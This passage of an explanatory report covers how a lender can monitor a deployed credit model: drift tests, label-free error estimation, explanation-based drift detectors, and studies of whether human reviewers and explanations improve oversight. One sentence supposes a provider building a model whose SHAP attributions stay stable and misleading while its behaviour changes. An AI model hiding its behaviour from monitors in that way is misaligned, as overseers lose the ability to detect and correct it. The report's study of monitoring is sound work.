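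An average error rate since release can also hide a recent change. If the rate is 5% for twelve months and then 7% for three, the average is only 5.4%. One solution is to start a new sequential test every month and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months.

Control charts are a simpler option. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that researchers have used one type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, to monitor medical AI. The lender could calculate S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − 6) each month, where e(t) is the error rate in per cent. At an error rate of 5% the sum stays near zero. At 7% it grows by one a month, so an alarm level of 3 would catch the change with the third month's labels. A higher level would cause fewer false alarms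 but take longer to detect a change.

### Estimating errors before the labels arrive

If the lender knows what kind of drift it faces, it can estimate the current error rate from old labels. Importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes, gives each labelled launch case a weight equal to how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were then. Salaried applicants get a weight of 0.7/0.9 and self-employed ones a weight of 0.3/0.1. The estimated error rate is:

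0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × 4% + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) × 14% = 2.8% + 4.2% = 7%

The lender could have this estimate in the first week of the campaign, about a year before the defaults. But the method assumes pure covariate shift. If a recession also raised the error rate among self-employed applicants from 14% to 20%, the true overall rate would be 8.8%, but the estimate would still be 7%. The method also can't estimate the error rate for a kind of applicant who was absent at launch. A change to the application form in the same month could make the weights meaningless.

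Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its outputs. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, a 2023 paper, describes one that uses the fall in average confidence as its estimate of the fall in accuracy. Another counts every case below a certain level of confidence as wrong. If 5% of cases fell below that level at launch and 7% do now, the estimated error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. This works only while the model's confidence remains well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 90% chance occur about 90% of the time.

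Every method of estimating a model's performance without labels needs assumptions about how the data have shifted. Two lenders could have identical models and identical applicants, yet 8% of borrowers with a score of 600 default at one and 12% at the other. Any estimate that uses only applicants' files and scores would be the same for both lenders, so it would be wrong for at least one. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that label-free estimation is impossible if any kind of shift may occur. It becomes feasible under covariate shift, label shift or good calibration. These estimates can therefore entirely miss concept shift, the change that a recession is most likely to bring.

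*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) applies a sequential test to inputs alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that purely label-free tests rely on calibration assumptions that are difficult to check. They combine a few real labels with many guessed ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

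error rate = guessed rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − guessed rate on labelled cases)

Suppose a second model guesses the outcomes of 10,000 recent applications, and the credit model has an error rate of 6% when checked against those guesses. On 500 labelled cases, its error rate is 5.5% when checked against the guesses but 7% when checked against the true outcomes. Checking against the guesses therefore underestimates the error rate by 1.5 points on the labelled cases, and adding this to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 7.5%.

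The correction makes the estimate right on average even when the guesses are poor, and good guesses make it more precise than an estimate from the 500 labels alone. The labelled cases must come from the current population, although Zhang and colleagues call their limit on false alarms assumption-free. The lender's labels do not meet this condition, because they come from loans it approved a year ago. For credit, the method would need a random sample of current applicants and a faster way of labelling them. It is better suited to tasks such as reading payslips, because an officer can check 500 of them this week.

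### A risk score for five million veterans

Even with complete labels, the lender can overlook a decline by watching the wrong measure. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) algorithm to score over five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared CAN scores from 2016 to 2020 with patients' outcomes, using 27.8 million observations. The version they studied went into use in January 2019, but they recalculated all scores with its original formula, so the results for earlier years show how it would have performed.

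| Measure, with the top tenth of scores counted as high risk | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The same, among high-risk patients | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Patients without such an outcome whom CAN rated high-risk | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy, from the study's yearly counts | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, CAN wrongly rated about 18,000 more patients as high-risk, although its accuracy had not changed. Most of the changes in inputs came with the pandemic, when patients had fewer office visits and more remote ones.

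Much of the decline looks like label shift. CAN always rates a tenth of patients as high-risk, so when fewer patients fall ill, more of that tenth must be false alarms. If CAN had kept its 2016 rates of catching true cases and wrongly flagging others, the drop in outcomes alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 15%. Retraining can't change how often patients fall ill, although flagging fewer patients might help. The study didn't measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it can't rule out concept shift.

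The drift also affected a figure that managers use, the share of high-risk patients who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the share of false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

The lender should therefore count bad loans and wrong refusals separately, as far as it can, and compare predicted with actual default rates. A model's probabilities may become misleading even while it still ranks applicants well. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a simulation with real data in which a model that was never retrained had an average gap of 5.2 percentage points between predicted and observed admission rates, compared with 3.1 with weekly retraining.

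Drift can have more immediate effects. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that early in the pandemic, alerts from a sepsis model in use at US hospitals rose by 43%, and the model was temporarily switched off. Staff could see the rise from the number of alerts alone, without labels.

### Error rates by group

The lender should also calculate an error rate for each group, but the smaller the group, the less certain its rate. Among 820 labelled cases at launch, the lender would find:

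| Group | Labelled cases | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 738 | 4% | 2.6% to 5.4% |
| Self-employed | 82 | 14% | 6.5% to 21.5% |

The intervals are calculated as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval for the self-employed is so wide that the lender could easily miss a rise from 14% to 20%. To detect that rise with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before, the lender needs about 230 labelled self-employed cases, or about 2,300 labelled cases in all. Detecting a rise from 14% to 16% would take about 19,000 labelled cases in all.

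Testing many groups brings back the problem of false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is 64%. The lender can choose a few groups in advance and check more cases from the small ones. It could also pool its counts with those of other lenders through the provider, which has its own legal duty to monitor the system.

Davis and colleagues tracked such differences over ten years. They trained models on data from 2013 surgeries at veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations. The models followed the structure of an established risk calculator, but nobody used them to treat patients.

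Even this dataset was small for some questions. The 2013 test set contained about 2,600 operations on women, and at the overall death rate of 1.1%, fewer than 30 of these patients would have died. The models appeared 8.6 points better at identifying patients who would die among women than among men, but the confidence interval ran from 22.5 points worse to 21.5 points better. The small number of deaths limits precision, and a lender with few defaults in a group would have the same difficulty.

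As the gaps between groups changed over time, updating the models to suit the whole population restored fairness in some cases and widened the gaps in others. If the provider retrains the credit model and the overall error rate drops from 7% to 5%, the lender still has to check whether it also dropped for the self-employed.

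## Using explanations to monitor a system over time

Researchers developed feature attributions to explain single outputs. A lender that computes them for every application also gets a dataset with one row per applicant and one column per input, which it can test for drift like any other dataset. Amazon and Google offer monitoring services that do this. Decker and colleagues point out that these services treat changing attributions as a possible sign of a failing model, but that it is unclear when this sign is reliable.

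### Telling old explanations from new ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a test for whether a model uses its inputs differently on new data. At the lender it would work like this:

1. Take applications from launch that the provider did not use for training, and compute the attributions for each. With the one-line credit model, every applicant gets three numbers, for debt, missed payments and years in the job.
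2. Do the same for this month's applications, with the same model and the same comparison customer.
3. Mark the launch rows 0 and the new rows 1. Train a second model, the detector, on half of the rows to predict the mark from the attributions.
4. Run the detector on the other half and calculate its AUC, the probability that it gives a random new row a higher score than a random launch row.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, look at which attributions the detector relies on.

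An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, so the attributions look the same as at launch. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression as the detector because its coefficients show which inputs are involved in a change.

Inputs can drift without affecting the model. Suppose the lender records whether people apply by phone or computer, and the share applying by phone rises from 40% to 70%. The population stability index for that field is 0.38, a substantial change. But the credit model doesn't use the field, so its attribution is zero for everyone in both months. If the other inputs look the same as before, the AUC stays at about 0.5.

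The reverse can happen when inputs change only in combination. In this example everyone has spent five years in the job:

| Debts | Missed payments | Score | Attribution to debt | Attribution to missed payments | Share at launch | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 680 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | None | 650 | −30 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 30% | Two | 620 | 0 | −60 | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | Two | 580 | −35 | −65 | 25% | 40% |

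In both months, half of the applicants have high debts and half have missed payments, so a drift test on either input alone finds nothing. The attributions do change, because more applicants now have both problems, for which the model deducts extra points. A detector that learned this pattern perfectly would reach an AUC of 0.65. Refusals rise from 25% to 40%, so in this case the lender would also notice the change by counting them.

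Counting refusals can miss a change in the applicants. If applicants with debts of 30% and one missed payment replace applicants with debts of 50% and no missed payments, every score is still 650, so the number of refusals stays the same. Only the attributions show that applicants now lose 30 points for missed payments instead of for debt.

Mougan and colleagues simulated 50,000 cases before and after a change that raised the correlation between two inputs from zero to 0.2. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found no difference in the individual inputs but a clear one in the attributions. They also trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and compared its attributions with those for US states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California in 2018 was the closest match. Puerto Rico differed most, and citizenship status contributed most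 to that difference. The populations of California and Puerto Rico differ more than a lender's applicants would usually change in a month, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would catch ordinary drift.

### When a plain drift test does as well

If the model and the explanation method stay fixed, attributions can change only when the inputs do. In principle, a test that examines all inputs together can therefore find any change the detector finds. In the example with four kinds of applicant, a flexible classifier trained on debts and missed payments would also reach 0.65. Attributions help by leaving out what the model ignores and by letting simple tests detect some changes in combinations of inputs.

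Even this advantage nearly disappears for a scorecard that adds up points. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The attribution is a rescaled copy of the input, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives the same result for both. The test on attributions still skips inputs with no weight, but the lender can find those by reading the scorecard.

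Attributions are more useful when the model itself changes. After the provider's January update, the lender can run the old and new versions on the same files. A drift test would detect no change because the inputs are identical, but the attributions may show that the new version deducts twice as many points as the old one when an applicant has been in their job only a short time.

### Finding the input behind extra errors

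After an alarm, the lender needs to know what to repair. Decker and colleagues developed explanatory performance estimation (XPE), which estimates, without new labels, how much a shift has worsened a model's performance and how much each input contributed to the change.

XPE first uses optimal transport to pair new applications with launch applications so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. It then assumes that both partners have the same label. Finally, it replaces different combinations of the new application's inputs with the launch partner's values, and uses Shapley values to divide the resulting change in estimated performance among the inputs.

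Suppose a software update makes the lender's agent read half-month payslips as full-month ones. A new file shows debts of 50%, two missed payments and one year in the job. It scores 560 and is refused. XPE pairs it with a launch file that scored 610 and differs only in having debts of 25%. The launch applicant got a loan and repaid it, so XPE counts the new refusal as a mistake. Changing the debt figure back to 25% removes the mistake, so XPE attributes all of it to debt, and the lender knows to check how the agent reads income.

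The method works here because the update changed the files but not the applicants' ability to repay. In a recession, the borrowed labels would be out of date. Decker and colleagues prove that if the pairing is right and the chance of each label differs by at most ε between partners, the estimated error rate is off by at most 2ε. Even a difference of one percentage point therefore allows an error of up to two points, as large as the rise from 5% to 7%.

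XPE was tested on nine datasets against two simpler methods. One compares the ordinary attributions of paired cases. The other keeps attributions only for inputs in which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds drift. On four image datasets with simulated camera faults, such as fog or specks on the lens, the tests checked whether the model's performance recovered when the shift was undone in the parts of an image to which a method attributed the drop. The average correlation between attribution and recovery ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE, depending on the dataset and fault, and never exceeded 0.32 for the simpler methods.

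The results were much weaker for tabular data, the kind a lender has. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column of each of four datasets and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then compared the performance change that XPE attributed to the column with the actual change, for two types of model per dataset. The correlation was 0.43 in one of the eight cases and at most 0.12 in the others. A variant that uses the model's uncertainty instead of borrowed labels reached 0.31 and 0.23 on one dataset where XPE reached 0.09 and 0.06. The simpler methods did worse than XPE in every case. A lender shouldn't rely on any of these methods to find a faulty column without also checking the data.

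### Finding the subgroup behind a jump in refusals

Managers can see that a model's decisions have changed long before they know whether the decisions are right. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, therefore explains changes in a model's average prediction, which requires no labels. The method attributes the change to subgroups that have become more or less common.

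Suppose the lender's model is a small decision tree that refuses people who have missed payments and whose debts are at least 40% of income:

| | Launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with missed payments | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those applicants with debts of 40% or more | 60% | 75% |
| All applicants refused | 30% | 45% |

ShapShift replaces the launch percentages with the current ones, one at a time, in every possible order. Updating the share of applicants with missed payments adds 6 points to the refusal rate if it comes first and 7.5 if it comes second, so the method attributes the average, 6.75 points, to this factor. It attributes the remaining 8.25 points to the rise in high debts among people with missed payments. Each percentage can change independently because it is measured within a subgroup. If the method used shares of all applicants, raising one would require lowering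 others, and there is no single correct way to do that.

A forest of many trees has no single set of subgroups, so ShapShift analyses each tree separately. It calculates how much of the change each tree's subgroups leave unexplained and reports the tree with the smallest remainder. For a neural network, it builds a stand-in tree and chooses the splits to keep the remainder small.

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years, using census data and five tasks such as predicting income or employment. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model. They also reweighted the data to change one subgroup's share at a time and compared the effect with the attributions. The median correlation was above 0.998. Two baselines that they adapted from optimal transport reached 0.875 and 0.755 on neural networks and took about ten times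 as long.

The correlations may overstate ShapShift's advantage, because its test changed the same subgroup shares that it uses to calculate attributions, while the baselines' tests moved individual cases. The small unexplained remainder is stronger evidence, and because the method reports it each time, the lender can discard a poor explanation. Even with a good explanation, the head of credit risk must still decide whether refusing 45% of applicants is wrong. It may be right if more of them are in financial trouble.

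### Comparing the treatment of groups

The detector can compare groups of people as well as months. In his thesis, Mougan Navarro defines equal treatment as attributions that are statistically independent of a protected characteristic, such as sex. The lender would train a classifier to predict applicants' sex from their attributions, and an AUC of 0.5 would indicate equal treatment. The lender could repeat this every month to check whether the model had begun to treat men and women differently.

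Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal treatment in this sense. If the model deducts 30 points from many women for debt and 30 points from the same number of men for a missed payment, their scores match, but the classifier can still distinguish the two groups. The lender would then have to find out why, since the same formula applies to everyone and the women may simply have more debt.

An AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that errors fall equally on both groups either. Salaried and self-employed applicants can have matching attributions but very different error rates.

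Errors can also rise sharply in one group without changing which inputs look important. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) altered the age and race fields in COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the share that a model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Age was not among the five inputs with the largest attributions before or after the change. Zafar and colleagues looked only at the top-ranked inputs, so a detector trained on all the attributions might have detected a change. Once labels were available, counting errors by group would have shown the rise directly.

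### Changes that attributions miss

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift, such as a rise in defaults among borrowers whose files look the same as before.

The detector can also miss the increase in self-employed applicants caused by the advertising campaign, because type of employment is not an input to the one-line model. The detector ignores fields the model doesn't use, which avoided a false alarm about phones but hides a real problem here.

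Monitoring only the largest attributions loses further information. Zafar and colleagues added noise to a synthetic dataset and cut a model's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, yet its five largest attributions stayed the same and in the same order. In some of their other tests, the attributions and the model's performance both hardly changed, so a missing alarm did no harm. Their monitor combines attributions with drift tests and other signals. It raised an alarm in every test, but they did not try it on data without drift, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

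Attributions can give early warning when a model has two ways of reaching the right answer. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, simulated this in graphs, which record links such as payments between accounts. Either of two patterns could identify a positive case. As one faded, the model relied more on the other, and its attributions changed while its predictions were still correct. They counted a model as failing when its sets of plausible answers included the right one less than 90% of the time.

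In streams of 130 steps, the main signal typically came 8 to 13 steps before failure for three kinds of gradual change. For a fourth kind, it came 14 steps after failure. It gave no warning when both patterns vanished at once, and usually none for models that had not learned to work with the second pattern alone. When the background links became denser, the model failed in all 30 runs and the signal never responded. Drift tests on the graph's structure raised an alarm in at least 97% of those runs.

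But the structural tests had more false alarms. On real Bitcoin transactions without drift, one structural test raised an alarm in two of 15 runs and another in three, while the main attribution signal raised none. With artificial drift, that signal came a median of 27 steps before errors increased. However, when Szandala and Raczkowski replayed the real closure of a darknet market, none of the signals that work without labels gave a warning. Credit files are not graphs, so these lead times don't carry over to the lender. The results still suggest running both kinds of test, since each caught changes or avoided false alarms where the other did not.

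### Alarms that mislead

Attributions sometimes change even though the applicants and the model have not. LIME, for example, samples artificial cases at random, so two runs on the same file can give different explanations. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their experiments because they could not have distinguished this variation from drift. Attributions can also change when the lender switches to a different comparison customer. The lender therefore has to keep the comparison customer and the explanation software the same, or recalculate the launch attributions whenever either changes.

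Unfaithful attributions can also prevent an alarm. If a provider built its model to produce misleading SHAP attributions, they might stay stable while the model's behaviour changed.

Correlated inputs make it hard to identify the cause of a change. Suppose self-employed applicants have usually spent fewer years in their current job. ShapShift's stand-in tree for a neural network might split applicants by type of employment and attribute a rise in refusals to self-employment, even if the network uses only years in the job. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this risk for stand-in trees. Some versions of SHAP that allow for correlation can also attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model never uses. With such a version, the rise in applications by phone could set off an alarm after all.

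### What the calculations cost

Explaining an output takes much more computation than producing it. If the lender estimates Shapley values with 2,000 runs of the model per application, 10,000 applications a month require 20 million runs, which take less than six hours at a thousandth of a second each. A card company that explained 10,000 payments a minute in the same way would need more than 330 processors running constantly. But the detector only compares samples, so the company could explain 10,000 payments a month and use no more computation than the lender.

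Optimal transport needs more computation as the number of files grows, and the increase is faster than for ShapShift. To match 10,000 launch files with 10,000 new ones, XPE has to consider 100 million possible pairs, and doubling both sets quadruples that number. ShapShift's computation depends mainly on the number of subgroups, because it doesn't need the individual files again once it has calculated the percentages. The exact calculation is impractical for large trees, but Bewley and colleagues cut a tree with 1,000 end points back to 15 and explained its shift in 1.12 seconds, leaving 6.8% of the change unexplained.

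## Human reviewers and whether explanations help them

Monitoring software can compare the attributions for thousands of applications, but it doesn't decide whether to overturn a particular refusal. Lawmakers commonly give that job to a human reviewer and expect explanations to help her. Amoroso's argument that states must provide human oversight also depends on reviewers catching errors that the system cannot. In many experiments testing these expectations, reviewers have mostly failed to meet them.

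### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the reduction of risk as the main aim of oversight. They consider a person effective in this role if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** She can change the system or its effects. If the nightly mailing run ignores a credit officer's overrides, she has only a "pseudo-option".
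- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about her situation, including the risks, the ways to intervene and what each would achieve.
- **Self-control:** She can choose any available action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other interests. A bonus for every loan granted could pull her the other way.

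The first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

An explanation can directly supply only one of the four conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and they link the factor covering explanations and log files only to epistemic access. Training is the only factor on their list that supports all four conditions.

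Even epistemic access requires more than an explanation. The applicant whose payslip covered half a month received a faithful explanation of her score, which showed 35 points deducted for debt, but the officer had to open the payslip to find the mistake. It would also help the officer to know that the model errs on 14% of self-employed applicants, which an explanation of a single score would not show.

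Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. One can calculate a minimum for a reviewer of loan decisions.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Signal detection theory describes how well someone distinguishes a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to human oversight in a 2024 paper. For a reviewer, the wrong outputs are the signal. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and F the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. With the lender's 500 wrong and 9,500 right outputs a month, the number of errors after review is:

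errors = 500 × (1 − H) + 9,500 × F

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, 500 of which are wrong. She corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and overturns 10% of the right ones. This leaves 200 of the original errors and adds 950 new ones, so the total rises from 500 to 1,150. Only 300 of her 1,250 overrides are justified.

Her review reduces errors only if 9,500 × F is less than 500 × H. At H = 60%, F has to stay below about 3.2%. The limit depends on how often the model is wrong:

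| Model's error rate | Highest share of right outputs she can overturn without adding errors overall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 8% | 5.2% |
| 14%, as for self-employed applicants | 9.8% |

A more accurate model therefore leaves less room for the reviewer's own mistakes. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than on a wrong refusal would have to weight the two errors differently.

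The theory separates the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong outputs from her threshold for overriding. It measures the ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. If she demands stronger evidence before she overrides, H and F both fall but d′ stays the same. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, at her best threshold she would correct about 12% of wrong outputs and overturn 0.4% of right ones. Her reviews would remove 62 errors a month and add 34, a net reduction of 28 that leaves 472.

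To do much better, the reviewer needs a higher d′, which measures how well she distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation that makes her accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, only moves her threshold. That would reduce errors if she overrides too often, but the lender could get the same benefit by asking her to review less.

### The hours it takes

At six minutes each, checking all 10,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours a month, the work of about seven officers.

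Reviewing a random sample of 500 outputs takes only 50 hours, but it leaves about 475 of the 500 wrong outputs unexamined, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. It can easily miss a rare fault. If the lender's agent misreads 20 payslips from one employer, the sample has a 36% chance of including none of them.

The estimated error rate also depends on the reviewer's judgment. If she disputes 60% of wrong outputs (H) and 10% of correct ones (F), she will dispute 12.5% of all outputs when the true error rate is 5%, and 13.5% when it is 7%. An analyst can correct for this only if he knows her H and F. In the first case, the corrected rate is (12.5 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 5%.

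Sterz and colleagues suggest letting software preselect the outputs to review. Reviewing only the 1,500 applications that score between 580 and 620 would take 150 hours. Suppose these include 200 of the month's errors. An officer who corrects 60% of those errors (H = 60%) could wrongly overturn up to 9.2% of the other 1,300 outputs before she added more errors than she corrected. If she overturned 5% of them, she would correct 120 errors and add 65.

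The applicant with the misread payslip scored 560, so this selection would have missed her. A small change would alter the decision when a score is near the cut-off, but a wrong income figure can produce a score far from it. The lender would also need a random sample.

### Early experiments on explanations

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) is an early test of how well people use an algorithm's advice. Online workers predicted how criminal defendants would behave before trial and whether borrowers would repay, with an algorithm's prediction presented in different ways. The advice made their predictions more accurate, but they were poor at judging when to depart from it, and they used it in racially biased ways. Explanations didn't help them use the algorithm's predictions better, but making their own prediction first did.

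In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions. They divided 300 online workers into six groups of 50. Three groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and three predicted whether people had a high income. Each person judged 50 cases. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw both the prediction and a rule that explained it.

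The AI was right in about 84% of the income cases, and its predictions made participants more accurate. It was right in only 69% of the reoffending cases, and there its predictions made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either task. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right, but explanations didn't make them better at judging when to follow it. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and ten of them had seen no explanations.

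Alufaisan and colleagues included a group that saw predictions alone, so they could separate the benefit of the predictions from any benefit of the explanations. The participants were laypeople, and the experiment was planned to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

Jabbour and colleagues found similar difficulties among clinicians in their 2023 paper, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray the model relied on.

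| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

For the biased model, the explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned a specialist. Showing the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

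In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Adding explanations made no significant difference on average.

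They also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. This suggests that the lender should use officers where they have information the model lacks, such as what is on the payslip. If officers see only the model's three inputs, they will probably make its decisions worse.

### What newer studies have changed

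More recent experiments have tested which errors explanations help people notice, and which people they help. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 online participants to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time, a task very close to the lender's. The applicants came from real loan records, but Goyal and colleagues invented their gender and university and trained the models to be biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

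Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw only the university, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender. Half of the conditions included a chart showing how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped participants recognise bias when gender was an input, but not when the model used university instead. In both cases, participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women. Their measured accuracy rose, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because the experimenters had built a link between gender and repayment into the data.

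After the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the model favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each one was associated with gender. When the bias worked through the university, people who had both charts and this information made fairer decisions in the second round. Without charts, the disclosures made no significant difference to people's decisions.

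Everyone received the disclosures between rounds, after answering a question about fairness, so practice and the question may have contributed to the change. But the groups without charts went through the same sequence and did not become significantly fairer, so these two factors are less likely to be the whole explanation. At the lender, a reviewer who sees "short time in job: −20 points" may need to know that self-employed applicants tend to have shorter records to recognise a possible problem.

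Professionals don't necessarily do better than online workers. For its 2025 study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Explaining the AI's score would not solve this problem, because it lies in the reviewers' intentions.

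Reviewers may also barely read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues analysed how 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Most also saw an explanation as highlighted data, a bar chart or text, all containing the same information.

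Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases. In a later round, the experimenters hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. This was a harsh test because the case was the easiest one and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. But a reviewer who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the model will miss the errors they both make.

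Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after participants saw the AI's suggestions, about level with the AI's own 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds at these rates:

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanations, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text explanations, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar charts, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

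Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. In signal detection terms, the text shifted their threshold for agreeing with the AI but left them with little ability to tell when it was right. Experienced participants who saw bar charts did slightly worse than chance. Spillner and colleagues designed their experiments for another purpose and did not test the subgroup differences statistically, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The results still give a reason to distrust reviewers' reports that an explanation convinced them, since the same information persuaded people more often as text than as highlighting.

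The newer studies make the earlier conclusion more specific. Explanations can help reviewers who read them, know what to look for and want to act on what they find, but simply adding explanations to the screen often makes reviewers more likely to agree with the model.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, later examined the laws that rely on reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on a particular output, so his criticism doesn't cover analysts who study error rates.

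His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score.

Green also objects that the policies make flawed systems easier to defend. An agency can justify buying an algorithm by claiming it outperforms staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff make the final decision. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose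 to put the system into use.

Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never change any.

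He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing:

1. It would check that the use does not cross a red line, such as a violation of fundamental rights.
2. It would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
3. If people were to work with the algorithm, it would show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. It would test laypeople first and then practitioners.
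4. It would plan how to monitor their work after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body would then need to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model for city departments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council must approve new surveillance technology. A private lender has no such body above it. The closest equivalent would be approval by a banking regulator, although this would give applicants less of a say.

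### The reply that better design can work

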